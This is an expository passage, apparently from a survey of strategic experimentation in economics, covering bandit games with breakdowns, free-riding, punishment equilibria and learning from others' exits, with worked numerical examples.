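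In the simplest version of their model, a good machine never fails and a bad one breaks down at random times, at rate λ. A single breakdown proves the machine bad, and everyone switches permanently to the safe machine. As long as there is no breakdown, the players become more confident, so the cut-off determines whether they start using the machine rather than when they stop. Once they start, they abandon it only if it is bad, so the main risk is that they never try a good one.

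In Keller and Rady's numerical example, a safe machine costs 2 per unit of time and each breakdown of a risky machine costs 8. The breakdown rate of a bad machine, λ, and the discount rate, r, both equal 1, so a bad machine costs 8 per unit of time on average. A myopic player uses the risky machine only if its expected cost is below 2, which requires a belief above 0.75 that the machine is good.

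A player who looks ahead knows that they can switch to the safe machine after the first breakdown. If N players use a bad machine until then, each expects a cost of Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + s) in per-period units, where h is the cost of a breakdown and s the cost of the safe machine. This is 5 for a lone player and 4 for each member of a pair. A good machine costs 0. With s = 2, a lone player should therefore start if the probability of a bad machine is at most 2/5, and a cooperating pair if it is at most 2/4. The probability of a good machine must then be at least 0.6 for a lone player and 0.5 for a pair. In odds, these cut-offs are again the myopic cut-off multiplied by r/(r + Nλ), as with conclusive successes.

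The equilibria differ, however. In the symmetric equilibrium, two players start experimenting at any belief above about 0.544, compared with 0.6 for a lone player. Keller and Rady prove that some encouragement of this kind occurs whatever the parameters, even though a breakdown is as conclusive as a success was in the exponential model. When a player runs the machine for a while without a breakdown, the news is good but inconclusive. It makes the others more willing to try the machine, and what they then find out is still useful because nobody is certain yet. The same effect appears when good machines also break down occasionally.

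The players still free-ride. At a belief of 0.6, each of the two puts in 0.29 of full effort, so together they experiment a little more than half as fast as a lone player would. At 0.57, where a lone player would not experiment, the pair together put in 0.23. Their effort rises with the belief, and from 0.667 on both work full-time until a breakdown, which is also what a planner would want. Inefficiency is thus confined to groups that begin with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.667, and those that begin below 0.544 never learn anything.

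A pair that takes turns can start working at a lower belief. In one such equilibrium, player A works alone at beliefs from 0.517 to 0.564, player B works alone from 0.564 to 0.667, and both work above 0.667. At a belief of 0.55, the average cost per player is 1.87, compared with 1.96 in the symmetric equilibrium. At 0.65, taking turns has the higher average cost, 1.42 compared with 1.40, so neither equilibrium is better at all beliefs.

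Surprisingly, only A, who experiments first, benefits from this arrangement. While A experiments and B watches, B's expected cost is 2, the same as if there were no risky machine. If A has no breakdown, B must experiment alone next, starting at the belief where doing so is only just worthwhile, so A's work is worth nothing to B. A then watches B, and A's expected cost at a belief of 0.55 is 1.75. With conclusive successes, by contrast, the player who experimented at the most pessimistic beliefs did worse.

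Keller and Rady also find that more information can make players worse off. At beliefs where both players divide their effort in the symmetric equilibrium, they would turn down a free signal that might move the belief slightly up or down within that range. The signal would help a player make a better decision, but it would also change how much the other player experiments, and the loss from that change would exceed the gain from the better decision.

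### How one player responds to another

Hörner and Skrzypacz explain the difference between good and bad news by asking what a player should do if the others follow the lone player's policy. The table gives the answer for two players, as ranges of beliefs, for both the earlier numerical case with conclusive successes and the breakdown example.

| The player's best response | Successes (good news) | Breakdowns (bad news) |
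|---|---|---|
| Work alongside the other | above 0.41 | above 0.67 |
| Rest while the other works | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Work while the other rests | never | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Rest, as the other does | below 0.25 | below 0.54 |

The second row shows free-riding and the third shows encouragement. With breakdowns, a player whose belief is 0.58 can get the other to join by using the machine until the belief reaches 0.6. This takes one player about 0.08 units of time, while a bad machine lasts one unit on average before it fails. If the player used the machine alone until a breakdown, the expected cost would be 2.10, compared with 2 for the safe machine. With the other player ready to take over at 0.6, the expected cost falls to 1.70.

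With conclusive successes, a player at 0.24 has no such opportunity, because only a success can raise the belief, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. If successes are only suggestive, a range of beliefs like the one in the third row appears for good news too, because a success can lift the belief back above the cut-off while leaving some uncertainty.

Neither column describes an equilibrium, since the other player would also want to adjust. In the symmetric equilibria, encouragement also widens the range of beliefs at which players experiment, but free-riding keeps that range narrower than a planner would choose. When successes are conclusive, there is no encouragement effect to offset free-riding.

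These results all concern Markov equilibria, in which a player can influence the others only by changing what they believe about the arm.

### Players who do not discount

The encouragement effect comes from players' wish to get information sooner, so it should vanish if they don't care about timing. Bolton and Harris confirmed this in a sequel, *Strategic experimentation: The undiscounted case* (2000), which describes all the Markov equilibria of the Brownian model, including the asymmetric ones. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, extended the analysis of the symmetric equilibrium to a much wider class of risky arms, whose payoffs can mix continuous noise with sudden gains and losses and whose quality can take more than two values.

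Without discounting, total payoffs over an infinite future are infinite, so these models have players minimize the total amount by which they expect their payoffs to fall short of those of a player who knows the arm's quality. For that total to be finite, the players must eventually learn the truth even if nobody experiments. Keller and Rady therefore add a background signal as informative as a small, constant amount k₀ of experimentation. For consumers choosing between a familiar restaurant and a new one, guides and online reviews provide such a signal.

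In the notation used earlier, a player who uses the safe arm falls short by pg per unit of time on average, because the arm is good with probability p and the player is missing a gain of g. A unit of effort on the risky arm adds the expected loss ℓ(p). If the others put in K₋, a player who puts in k learns at speed k₀ + K₋ + k. Since only the total shortfall on the way to certainty matters, the player should minimize the shortfall per unit of information:

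[pg + kℓ(p)] / (k₀ + K₋ + k)

In the undiscounted game, a player does best to work full-time if pg is above (k₀ + K₋)ℓ(p) and to use the safe arm if it is below. With discounting and no background signal, the corresponding test was whether the player's payoff u was above K₋ℓ(p). Others' future actions can encourage a player now because they affect u. They don't affect pg, so there is no encouragement effect here.

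In the symmetric equilibrium, each player's share of effort is

k = [pg/ℓ(p) − k₀] / (N − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Take g = c = 1 and k₀ = 0.2. Experimentation then stops at a belief of about 0.14, whether there are two players or ten. At 0.3, two players together put in 1.1 units of effort and ten players together only 0.61. The players also free-ride on the background signal, and they experiment more when it is weaker.

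The same formula holds for good news, bad news and continuous noise, although these cases differ greatly when players discount. It also covers cases in which a large payoff is a bad sign. In one of Keller and Rady's examples, a payoff of 10 is three times as likely to come from a bad arm as from a good one, and a player who receives it may well give up on the arm.

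## Public payoffs: whether rewards and punishments can restore efficiency

In a Markov equilibrium with public payoffs, players respond only to their common belief. Suppose two players plan to work full-time until the belief falls to the cooperative cut-off, and player 1 rests for a while at a belief of 0.3. Player 2 can see that player 1 is shirking, but under a Markov strategy must act at every later belief as if player 1 had worked. Player 1 avoids the expected loss from working for a while, and the only penalty is that the information arrives later.

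*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2022) drops this restriction, so players can treat someone who shirked differently from someone who did not. The risky arm can pay through a noisy flow, as in Bolton and Harris's model, and through sudden successes, as in the models of Keller and Rady. Players choose an arm at regular intervals, because strategies that react to past behaviour are hard to define in continuous time. If the flow carries any information about the arm's quality, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the planner's solution as the intervals shrink towards zero.

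### Deciding for the whole group

A selfish player stops experimenting sooner than a planner would because they count only their own share of an experiment's value. If everyone will stop for good as soon as anyone shirks, a player must choose between a future in which all N experiment and one in which nobody does. When all N experiment, each player bears the loss from one experiment and learns from N of them, which is the planner's trade-off.

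This argument has a gap because the players choose at the same time. In the period when one of them shirks, the others are still experimenting, and the shirker sees their results without experimenting. These results are useless to the shirker only if the belief stays below p*, the cut-off below which a lone player would use the safe arm. The cooperative cut-off is lower than p*, so the belief can rise somewhat from there without reaching p*. Whether the threat works depends on how far one period's results can raise the belief. A noisy flow of payoffs moves it only slightly in a short period, but a sudden success can push it past p*.

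### Normal play and punishment

Hörner and colleagues build their equilibria from two modes of play. In normal play, everyone uses the risky arm whenever the belief is above a low threshold, set just above the cooperative cut-off. In punishment, everyone uses the safe arm unless the belief is above a high threshold, which can be close to 1. The group starts in normal play and moves to punishment after any player deviates. A deviation during punishment prolongs it. If no one deviates during punishment, a random draw that all players see determines whether the group returns to normal play in the next period.

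Players must be willing to carry out the punishment. Below p* this is easy, since nobody wants to experiment alone. Above p*, a player would rather experiment than obey, and above the myopic cut-off the risky arm even pays more immediately, but the prospect of returning to normal play makes up for this. Hörner and colleagues set the probability of a return so that obeying is exactly as good for a player as the best deviation. When the high threshold is close to 1, players in punishment learn almost nothing from each other, and their payoff falls to about that of a lone player. No equilibrium can push the average payoff below this level in the limit, because any player can ignore the others.

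An equilibrium of this kind is strongly symmetric, meaning that all players continue in the same way after any history, even one in which only one of them deviated. The group cannot, for instance, make a shirker do the next stretch of experiments alone. Hörner and colleagues prove that, as the periods shrink, the highest and lowest average payoffs in strongly symmetric equilibria are the same as in all perfect Bayesian equilibria, a broader class in which strategies can depend on the whole history.

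Still, the punishment harms the players who did their part as much as the one who shirked, so everyone would gain if the group agreed to ignore the deviation. The equilibrium does not prevent such an agreement, because it rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time.

### Why shirking does not pay when periods are short

Skipping one experiment at belief p saves about rℓ(p)Δ, where r is the discount rate, ℓ(p) is the expected loss from experimenting, and Δ is the length of a period.

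The critical beliefs are those just above the low threshold, where the players have little left to gain. If everyone works, the belief is about equally likely to rise or fall in the next step, typically by an amount proportional to √Δ. The group stops and gets a payoff of 0 if the belief falls, but continues normal play if it rises, with a payoff that increases with the belief. The expected gain is therefore also proportional to √Δ. If a player shirks, the others stop, and the shirker's later payoff is almost 0 because the belief is very unlikely to climb to p* within one period.

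√Δ shrinks more slowly than Δ, so the loss from shirking exceeds the saving once Δ is small enough. The formal proof uses a more cautious estimate of the loss, proportional to Δ to the power 3/4, which still exceeds the saving when Δ is small.

To see the sizes involved, take two players in Bolton and Harris's model. A good arm gains 1 per unit of time relative to the safe arm and a bad one loses 1, the noise σ equals the gap of 2 between them, and the discount rate is 1. The lone player's cut-off is then 0.333 and the cooperative one 0.276. With a low threshold of 0.30, a player just above it faces these amounts:

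| Length of a period | Saved by shirking once | Lost in later payoffs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0047 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.00032 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000004 | 0.00003 |

The threshold can be anywhere above 0.276, but the closer it is to 0.276, the more slowly the payoff rises just above the threshold and the shorter the periods have to be. At 0.276 itself, the payoff starts out flat and the argument no longer works, so the equilibria approach the planner's solution but may not reach it.

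### When news comes only as sudden successes

Suppose the players learn only from successes, which a bad arm also produces, but less often. When the belief is just above the low threshold, a period without a success takes it below, and everyone stops whether or not somebody shirked. A punishment therefore matters only after a success, and the chance of a success is proportional to Δ. The saving from shirking and the expected loss from punishment now shrink at the same rate, so shorter periods no longer make the loss exceed the saving.

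*Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, a 2014 paper by Hörner, Klein and Rady that covers only this case, describes the choice at the threshold as giving the risky arm one last chance. At the lowest threshold that an equilibrium can sustain, the cost of that chance equals what a player would lose by shirking:

rℓ(p) = Nλ(p)V_N − (N − 1)λ(p)V₁

Let λ(p) be the expected rate of successes from one player's experiments at belief p. Let V_N be each player's payoff after a success if normal play continues, and V₁ a lone player's payoff at the same belief. If all N players experiment, successes arrive at rate Nλ(p) and are followed by V_N, but if one shirks, the rate falls to (N − 1)λ(p) and successes are followed by V₁.

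If a success leaves the belief at or below p*, V₁ is 0 and the equation becomes the planner's own condition for stopping. Full efficiency is therefore possible if a success at the cooperative cut-off does not raise the belief above the lone player's cut-off. In the earlier example with suggestive successes, each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four, and the lone player's cut-off is 0.322. The stopping beliefs are:

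| Number of players | Symmetric Markov equilibrium | Best equilibrium with punishments | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.302 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

With two players, a success at a belief of 0.25 raises the belief to 0.571. A shirker would then willingly experiment alone, so the threat that others will stop is weak. With ten players, a success at a belief of 0.094 raises it only to 0.294, and the shirker faces a complete end to experimentation. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, larger groups fell further short of the cooperative amount, but with rewards and punishments a larger group makes efficiency attainable.

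For very patient players, the condition is roughly that λ₁/λ₀, the ratio of a good arm's success rate to a bad arm's, is less than N, the number of players. The cooperative cut-off odds are about 1/N of the lone player's, and a success multiplies the odds by λ₁/λ₀, so a smaller ratio keeps the odds below the lone player's cut-off after a success at the cooperative cut-off. Hörner and colleagues show that if the ratio is N or more, the players cannot achieve full efficiency, however patient they are.

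Even a faint flow of information makes a large difference in the limit as periods become short. In one example, five players learn from successes and from a flow that reveals very little about the arm. The lone player's cut-off is 0.45, the symmetric Markov equilibrium stops at 0.40, and the best equilibria approach the cooperative cut-off of 0.27. In a nearly identical example without the flow, the best equilibria stop at about 0.40. This jump probably reflects the limit more than the behaviour of real groups, because a fainter flow moves the belief less in a given time and so needs shorter periods to deter shirking.

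Hörner and colleagues don't model breakdowns, but they conjecture that efficiency is possible in that case too. In the earlier numerical example, two cooperating players start using the machine at a belief of 0.5, and a lone player starts at 0.6. After a short period without a breakdown, the belief is still close to 0.5, which is too low for a lone player to use the machine, so the other player can credibly refuse to continue with a shirker. Hörner and Skrzypacz's survey had already listed bad news among the efficient cases.

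### Why conclusive successes are different

After a conclusive success, every player uses the risky arm regardless of earlier play, so nobody can credibly threaten to stop. V_N and V₁ both equal g, the expected gain from a good arm, and λ(p) = λp. The equation reduces to rℓ(p) = λpg, the lone player's condition for stopping.

This agrees with the discrete-time theorem of Heidhues and colleagues, which limits the number of experiments even when players can reward and punish one another. After the last experiment in their model, all players stop if it failed and continue if it succeeded, regardless of who did what.

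With an informative flow, no experiment near the threshold is certain to be the last, because its result may well raise the belief and keep the group experimenting. With suggestive successes, an experiment may be the last if it fails, but if it succeeds, what the players do next can depend on whether anyone shirked. In both cases a shirker has something to lose, unlike when successes are conclusive.

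The equilibria of Hörner and colleagues exist when time is divided into periods, and continue to do so as the periods get shorter, unlike the equilibria in which players switch roles infinitely often.

Punishments can still make the group experiment faster when successes are conclusive. Hörner and colleagues construct strongly symmetric equilibria in which everyone works full-time until the belief falls to just above p*. In a narrow range above p*, the players randomize, and the game has two symmetric continuations with different payoffs. The players can reward work at higher beliefs with the better continuation and punish shirking with the worse one.

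In the earlier numerical case with conclusive successes, these equilibria give each of two players a payoff of about 0.075 at a belief of 0.34, roughly twice that in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. Punishments recover about two thirds of the gain from cooperating rather than playing alone, although the total amount of experimentation does not change.

### What the punishments depend on

The theorem shows that efficient play is possible but does not predict it. The same game also has equilibria in which players do no better than they would alone, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. In a 2019 version of the article, Hörner and colleagues compare their result with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can sustain cooperation although each would gain by defecting in any single round. Players still have to overcome the temptation to free-ride, and Markov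 equilibria remain a good way to study that temptation. Hörner and colleagues also caution that dividing time into periods differently might give different results.

The construction also requires public payoffs, so that all players share one belief. They then all know which arm normal play requires at any moment, and can tell that a player who uses the safe arm when the group should be experimenting has deviated.

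Suppose instead that the ten players with suggestive successes saw only each other's actions. A player who has had a run of failures might believe that the arm is hardly worth trying, while others who have had a success are still optimistic. If that player stops, the others cannot tell whether the player has had bad results or is shirking. If they punish every stop, they will often give up on a good arm, but if they punish none, nothing deters shirking. When payoffs are private, players therefore need other ways to discipline one another, such as the conclusions they draw from an unexpected move.

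## Seeing only actions when stopping is final: two players

When payoffs are private, a player learns about the other's results mainly by seeing whether the other is still using the risky arm. Continuing suggests that the results cannot have been too bad, while giving up suggests that they were poor. This inference is simplest when a switch to the safe arm is final. A player then cannot stop temporarily and let the other experiment, so stopping can only mean that they no longer think the risky arm is worth trying.

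In *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007) study this game for two players. In each period, each player who is still using the risky arm decides whether to stay or to stop for good. Each sees when the other stops, but not what the other earns. An earlier version (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille 2004) gives the example of fishermen at night, who can count the boats still at sea but cannot see what the others catch. The boats don't get in each other's way, so a fisherman cares about the others only because of what their staying or leaving reveals.

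### What staying and stopping reveal

The 2004 version contains an example with three periods and no discounting. The risky arm pays either 1 or −1 in each period, and a good arm is more likely to pay 1. Suppose that a good arm pays 1 with probability 0.75, a bad arm pays 1 with probability 0.25, and the prior belief is 0.4. A payoff of 1 then triples the odds that the arm is good, and a payoff of −1 divides them by three.

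Suppose also that both players use the arm in period 1 and that each stays for period 2 only after a payoff of 1. Player 1 gets 1, so the odds rise from 0.667 to 2 and the belief from 0.4 to 0.667. Player 1 stays, and in period 2 sees what player 2 has done:

- Player 2 stays with probability 0.75 if the arm is good and 0.25 if it is bad. Seeing player 2 stay therefore triples the odds again, to 6, and raises player 1's belief to 0.857.
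- Player 2 stops with probability 0.25 if the arm is good and 0.75 if it is bad. Seeing player 2 stop takes the odds back to 0.667 and the belief back to 0.4.

Player 1 also gets a second payoff in period 2. If that payoff was 1 but player 2 stopped, or it was −1 but player 2 stayed, the belief is 0.667 and player 1 stays for period 3. If the payoff was −1 and player 2 stopped, the belief is 0.18 and player 1 stops.

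These strategies form an equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is 0.083, compared with 0.069 for a lone player and 0.091 for players who see each other's payoffs. In this example, seeing only actions gives players somewhat more than half of what they would gain from seeing payoffs.

The same calculation works for any strategy of the other player. While player 2 is still active, player 1's odds are

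While player 2 is still active, player 1's odds that the arm is good equal the odds from player 1's own payoffs, multiplied by the chance that player 2 would still be active if the arm is good and divided by the chance that player 2 would still be active if it is bad.

If player 2 has stopped, the two chances are the chances that player 2 would stop in exactly the period when it did. The first factor depends only on what player 1 has earned, and the second only on player 2's strategy and what everyone can see.

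### Why players use cut-offs

A player's private belief is the belief they would have from their own payoffs alone. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove that in every Nash equilibrium, each player stays as long as their private belief is above a cut-off. The cut-off depends only on the period and on whether, and when, the other player stopped. By contrast, Keller and colleagues show that when payoffs are public and players can switch freely, identical players never all use cut-offs in a Markov perfect equilibrium.

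If staying is worthwhile at one private belief, it is also worthwhile at every higher one, provided the other player's observed actions are the same. Any plan for continuing has one expected payoff if the arm is good and another if it is bad. The payoff is negative if the arm is bad, because every further use then loses money on average, so a worthwhile plan must have a positive payoff if the arm is good. A player with a higher private belief can follow the same plan and thinks the arm is more likely to be good, so the plan is worth more to them.

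Since the argument doesn't depend on how the other player behaves, a cut-off is the best response to any strategy. It also rules out randomizing, because a player is indifferent at only one private belief, and the chance of holding exactly that belief is zero if payoffs vary continuously, as the theorem assumes.

The theorem is about beliefs, and a higher payoff need not make a player more confident that the arm is good. If very large payoffs come mostly from bad arms, a player may sensibly stop after a very large payoff and continue after a smaller one.

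### How the cut-offs move

While both players stay, the cut-offs never rise. Suppose a lone player would stop at a belief of 0.25, or odds of one third. If the other player's staying has doubled the odds, a player reaches the same overall belief when their own payoffs alone imply odds of one sixth, or a private belief of 0.143. If it has tripled the odds, a private belief of 0.1 is enough. The actual cut-offs are lower still, because a player who stays will also learn from the other's later decisions.

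That second effect makes the result hard to prove. The value of watching the other player could be high in one period, for example because the other is likely to decide soon, and lower in the next, which would push the cut-off back up. Rosenberg and colleagues show that with two players this effect never outweighs the growing evidence from the other's staying. Their proof does not extend to larger groups.

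If the other player stays long enough, at least one player's cut-off falls towards zero, and in a symmetric equilibrium both do. A player who has seen the other stay for a long time then stops only if their own results have been very bad.

Once the other player stops, they provide no more information, and the remaining player continues until their overall belief falls to a lone player's cut-off. The other player's record now multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the cut-off for the remaining player's private belief stays constant. If a lone player's cut-off is 0.25, or odds of one third, and the other player's record halves the odds, the remaining player needs odds of two thirds from their own payoffs, or a private belief of 0.4. A player whose private belief is already lower stops immediately.

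A stop always makes the remaining player more pessimistic than they would have been if the other had stayed. Compared with knowing nothing about the other player, however, a late stop can be good news, because the other player's earlier results were good enough to keep them going. Suppose that 80% of players with a good arm and 10% of players with a bad arm would still be active at the start of period 5, and that 8% of all players with a good arm and 4% of all players with a bad arm would stop in that period. Seeing the other player still active at the start of period 5 multiplies the odds that the arm is good by eight. A stop in period 5 reduces that factor to two, which still leaves the remaining player more optimistic than their own payoffs alone would justify.

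### Can two players keep each other going?

Rosenberg and colleagues prove that if the arm is bad, both players eventually stop, even though cut-offs fall as each player is reassured by the other's staying. If one player were going to stay forever whatever their results, their staying would eventually give the other no new information. From then on, only the other player's own payoffs would change their belief, and with a bad arm these would eventually lower it enough for them to stop. If the arm is good, there is a positive chance that both players stay forever, but also some chance that they abandon it.

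The same analysis covers firms that decide when to make an irreversible investment, where each firm sees what its own project would have paid and whether the other firm has invested. A firm that invests in period 5 gets all the payoffs from then on, while a player who stops in period 5 has had all the payoffs up to then. These two amounts add up to the same total whichever period is chosen, so one problem is the mirror image of the other. As long as the other firm holds back, a firm needs an increasingly high belief before it invests, because the other's delay is bad news.

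### One game under both rules of observation

The 2007 article shows how players behave when they see only each other's actions. To find out what players lose by not seeing payoffs, Rosenberg, Antoine Salomon and Vieille solved one stopping game both with and without observable payoffs in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (published in 2013). The model is in continuous time, and a single success proves that the risky arm is good. A good risky arm pays nothing until its first success, which comes at a random time at rate λ, and from then on provides an income with a present value of γ. A player can switch permanently to the safe arm, worth s, at any time.

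Let one unit of time be the average time a good arm takes to succeed, so that λ = 1, and let the discount rate be 0.5. The safe arm is worth 100, a success is worth 300, and the prior belief is 0.5. Suppose for now that the two players' arms are either both good or both bad.

A player who experiments gives up 50 per unit of time from the safe arm. At belief p, the player succeeds at rate p and gains 200 from a success. A lone player therefore continues until the belief falls to 0.25, where 200p equals 50. From a prior of 0.5, that takes 1.10 units of time.

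#### When payoffs are public

If one player succeeds first, the other learns that their own arm is good too. An arm known to be good is worth 200 before its first success, because the player still has to wait for that success, so the news is worth 100. While both experiment, staying is therefore worth 200p + 100p = 300p per unit of time, and each is willing to continue until the belief falls to one sixth, as long as the other continues too. If both experiment without success, the belief falls to 0.25 at time 0.55 and to one sixth at time 0.80.

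Experimenting is worthwhile until 0.55 even for a player alone, and after 0.80 it isn't worthwhile even if the other player continues, so both players stop somewhere from 0.55 to 0.80. Within this range, each player wants to stay exactly as long as the other does, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe as a game of pure coordination. Stopping together at any time in the range is an equilibrium.

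The equilibrium in which the players stop latest is efficient. One player's experimenting at belief p is worth 200p to that player and 100p to the other. A planner would count both, which again makes 300p, and so would also stop at one sixth. If the two players could instead switch freely, they would never reach the efficient outcome using Markov strategies.

Irreversibility makes free-riding impossible. Suppose the belief is 0.2 and the other player is experimenting. Staying is worth 60 per unit of time and costs 50, so a player whose only alternative is to leave for good stays. If players could rest and come back after the other's success, a resting player would still get the 20 that comes from the other's experiments. Experimenting themselves would add only 40 and cost 50, so they would rest. When stopping is final, a player who stops loses the 20 as well, because they can no longer act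 on the other player's success.

But a player can still lose by trusting the other to continue. If each expects the other to stop at 0.55, both stop then, although both would do better to continue until 0.80.

#### When only actions are visible

If players see only each other's actions, neither learns anything from the other until the other might stop. Both therefore keep experimenting until 1.10, as a lone player would.

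The players cannot both plan to stop at 1.10. If player 2 were sure to stop then unless they had had a success, player 1 would wait a moment longer, because player 2 would stay only after a success, which would show that the arm is good. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player without a success therefore stops at a random time after 1.10.

Players without a success stop at a rate h that keeps their belief at exactly 0.25 while they stay. A player's own failures lower the odds that the arm is good at a rate of 1 per unit of time, so the other player's staying has to raise them equally fast. At time 1.10, one third of players with a good arm have had no success, and only they might still stop. The other player therefore stops at rate h if the arm is bad and h/3 if it is good. The difference, 2h/3, has to equal 1, so h is 1.5. Later, h falls towards 1, because by then almost every active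 player with a good arm has had a success.

When one player stops, the other learns that the first has had no success. If the other has had none either, their belief drops to 0.1 or less and they stop immediately. If the arm is bad, both stop at time 1.50 on average, after 3.0 units of experimentation between them. With public payoffs, they do between 1.1 and 1.6 units, and a planner would have them do 1.6.

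The extra experimentation does not benefit the players. Stopping at 1.10 is one of the choices among which a player is indifferent, and a player who stops then has learned nothing from the other. Each player's equilibrium payoff therefore equals that of a lone player.

In another equilibrium, player 1 stops at 1.10 unless they have had a success, and player 2 watches and then decides whether to stop. Player 1 has no reason to wait for player 2, who never stops before player 1 does and so reveals nothing. Player 2 does better than a lone player, because at 1.10 they learn whether player 1 has had a success. Rosenberg and colleagues also show that, for some parameter values, there are equilibria in which each player has any given number of possible stopping dates, alternating with the other player's.

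In the published article, they conclude that equilibrium payoffs are higher when results are public. In the numerical case, this holds for the symmetric equilibria and for the pair's average payoff when player 1 goes first. But player 2 gets 125.7 in that equilibrium, slightly more than the 125.3 each player gets when results are public and both stop as early as possible.

The comparison of stopping times depends a little on the prior. At a prior of 0.5, even the earliest stop with private payoffs comes later than the latest stop with public payoffs. At a prior of 0.34, a player with private payoffs may stop as early as time 0.44, whereas experimentation lasts until 0.47 in the efficient equilibrium with public payoffs. On average, a pair with private payoffs and a bad arm still continues longer, until about 0.72.

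With public payoffs, a player gains whenever the other is willing to experiment for longer. But with private payoffs, an opponent who plans never to stop is as useless as one who plans to stop at once, because neither one's actions depend on their results.

### Why watching may not change the stopping belief

With private payoffs, players in this game stop at the same belief as a lone player, 0.25, even though each can watch the other. If a player waits a little longer, the only thing they might see the other do is stop, which would be bad news and make them want to stop too. Only the chance of their own success can therefore make waiting worthwhile, and a lone player has the same chance.

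When payoffs are public, a player who waits may learn that the other has succeeded, and would then want to continue. Players are therefore willing to go on until their belief falls to one sixth.

The 2007 article finds that watching the other player does add to the value of staying, but in its model players decide only once per period. If the other player stays for another period, a doubtful player's belief can jump up enough to make them continue. In continuous time, when the other player stays for another moment, the belief rises only by a tiny amount, which in the symmetric equilibrium just offsets the effect of the player's own lack of success.

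### Arms that are only partly alike, or opposite

So far, both arms have had the same quality. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow the arms to have related but different qualities, as when two firms study similar but not identical molecules. Suppose each arm is good with probability 0.5 and the two have the same quality with probability 0.8. With private payoffs, players without a success still stop at random from time 1.10, but they have all stopped by 2.48. A player without a success can then be sure that an opponent who is still active has had one. Since the player's own arm may be different, their belief that it is good has still fallen to 0.25.

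The arms can also be negatively related. Hörner and Skrzypacz's survey gives the example of a disease that is either bacterial or viral, with one laboratory developing an antibiotic and another an antiviral drug. One laboratory's success is then bad news for the other. In the extreme case, exactly one of the two arms is good. The other numbers here stay as before.

If payoffs are public, a player's lack of success makes both players more pessimistic about that player's arm and more optimistic about the other. As long as both fail, the two effects cancel and both beliefs stay at 0.5, so neither player stops until one has a success. The other then learns that their own arm is bad and stops at once. If the relation is negative but less extreme, beliefs fall while both fail, but more slowly than a lone player's would, and the players stop when their beliefs reach 0.25. News from the other player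 can now only be bad, so it does not change the stopping belief.

If only actions are visible, a stop becomes good news, because it shows that the other player has had no success and raises the remaining player's belief back to 0.5. Each player is therefore willing to continue at beliefs below 0.25, hoping that the other will stop first. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a form of encouragement effect. In the unique equilibrium, players without a success stop at random times between 1.10 and 1.62, and the chance of seeing the other stop has to rise over time to offset their growing pessimism. Their payoff is again the same as a lone player's, because stopping at 1.10 is as good as stopping at any later time in that range.

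| Players' arms | What players see | When players without a success stop | Payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | Own payoffs | At 1.10 | 119.2 |
| Same quality | Actions and payoffs | Together, at an agreed time from 0.55 to 0.80 | 125.3 to 126.7 |
| Same quality | Actions only, symmetric equilibrium | One at a random time after 1.10, the other at once | 119.2 |
| Same quality | Actions only, player 1 goes first | Player 1 at 1.10, player 2 at once | 119.2 and 125.7 |
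| Opposite quality | Actions and payoffs | When the other has a success | 133.3 |
| Opposite quality | Actions only | One at a random time from 1.10 to 1.62, the other 1.10 later | 119.2 |

In all four combinations, whether the two players keep experimenting past the belief at which a lone player would stop depends on whether the news they may get from each other is good. They do so if their arms are similar and they see each other's payoffs, or if their arms are opposite and they see only each other's actions.

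Correlation also matters when players can switch freely and see each other's payoffs. In *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, Klein and Rady find that when players' arms have opposite qualities, there is always an equilibrium in cut-off strategies, and always one in which players learn as much in the long run as a planner would want. Neither is guaranteed when the arms have the same quality, as in the model of Keller and colleagues.

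### What if players could come back?

Whether stopping is final makes no difference to a lone player. A lone player who uses the safe arm learns nothing new, so if stopping was right once, it remains right. With two players, the one who has stopped can keep watching the other and may regret stopping.

For example, in the equilibrium in which player 1 goes first, player 1 stops at time 1.10, believing that the arm is good with probability 0.25. If the arm is good, player 2 has had a success by then with probability two thirds. So with probability one sixth, player 2 carries on after player 1 stops, which proves that the arm is good. Player 1 would then want to switch from the safe arm, worth 100, to the risky arm, worth 200, but can't because stopping is final.

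Letting players return would prevent such mistakes, but it would also change how they behave from the start. In the three-period example, suppose the prior is 0.38, and player 2 uses the arm in period 1 and stays for period 2 only after a payoff of 1. If player 1 can't return, the best choice is to use the arm from the start, which is worth 0.045. If player 1 can return, it is better to sit out the first two periods and join in period 3 only if player 2 stayed for period 2, which is worth 0.065. Player 2 could reason in the same way, and if both sat out, neither would learn anything.

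Once players can go back to the risky arm after leaving it, free-riding returns even when payoffs are private, and a switch to the safe arm no longer proves that a player's results were bad.

How restrictive it is to assume that stopping is final depends on the setting. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the assumption plausible where starting involves a substantial fixed cost, as it does for fishermen who would have to put out to sea again, and treat it as a benchmark elsewhere. In another of their examples, a firm that stops recruiting at a school could easily go back the following year. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that players in the 2007 model would want to return to the risky arm with positive probability. In 2016 they listed as an important open question whether any comparable cut-off rule remains optimal when players can return.

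## Seeing only exits in a large group

A large group has more sources of information than two players do, and if its members pooled their results, they would soon know almost everything about the risky arm. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) studies how much of this information the members learn when they see only who has left.

As in the two-player games above, leaving is final. The players' arms are related but not identical, as when many firms sell different products in the same new market. If demand is strong, most firms can make a profit, but a particular firm's product may still not appeal to buyers. Players who have had a success know that their arm is good and stay, so only players who have had no success leave.

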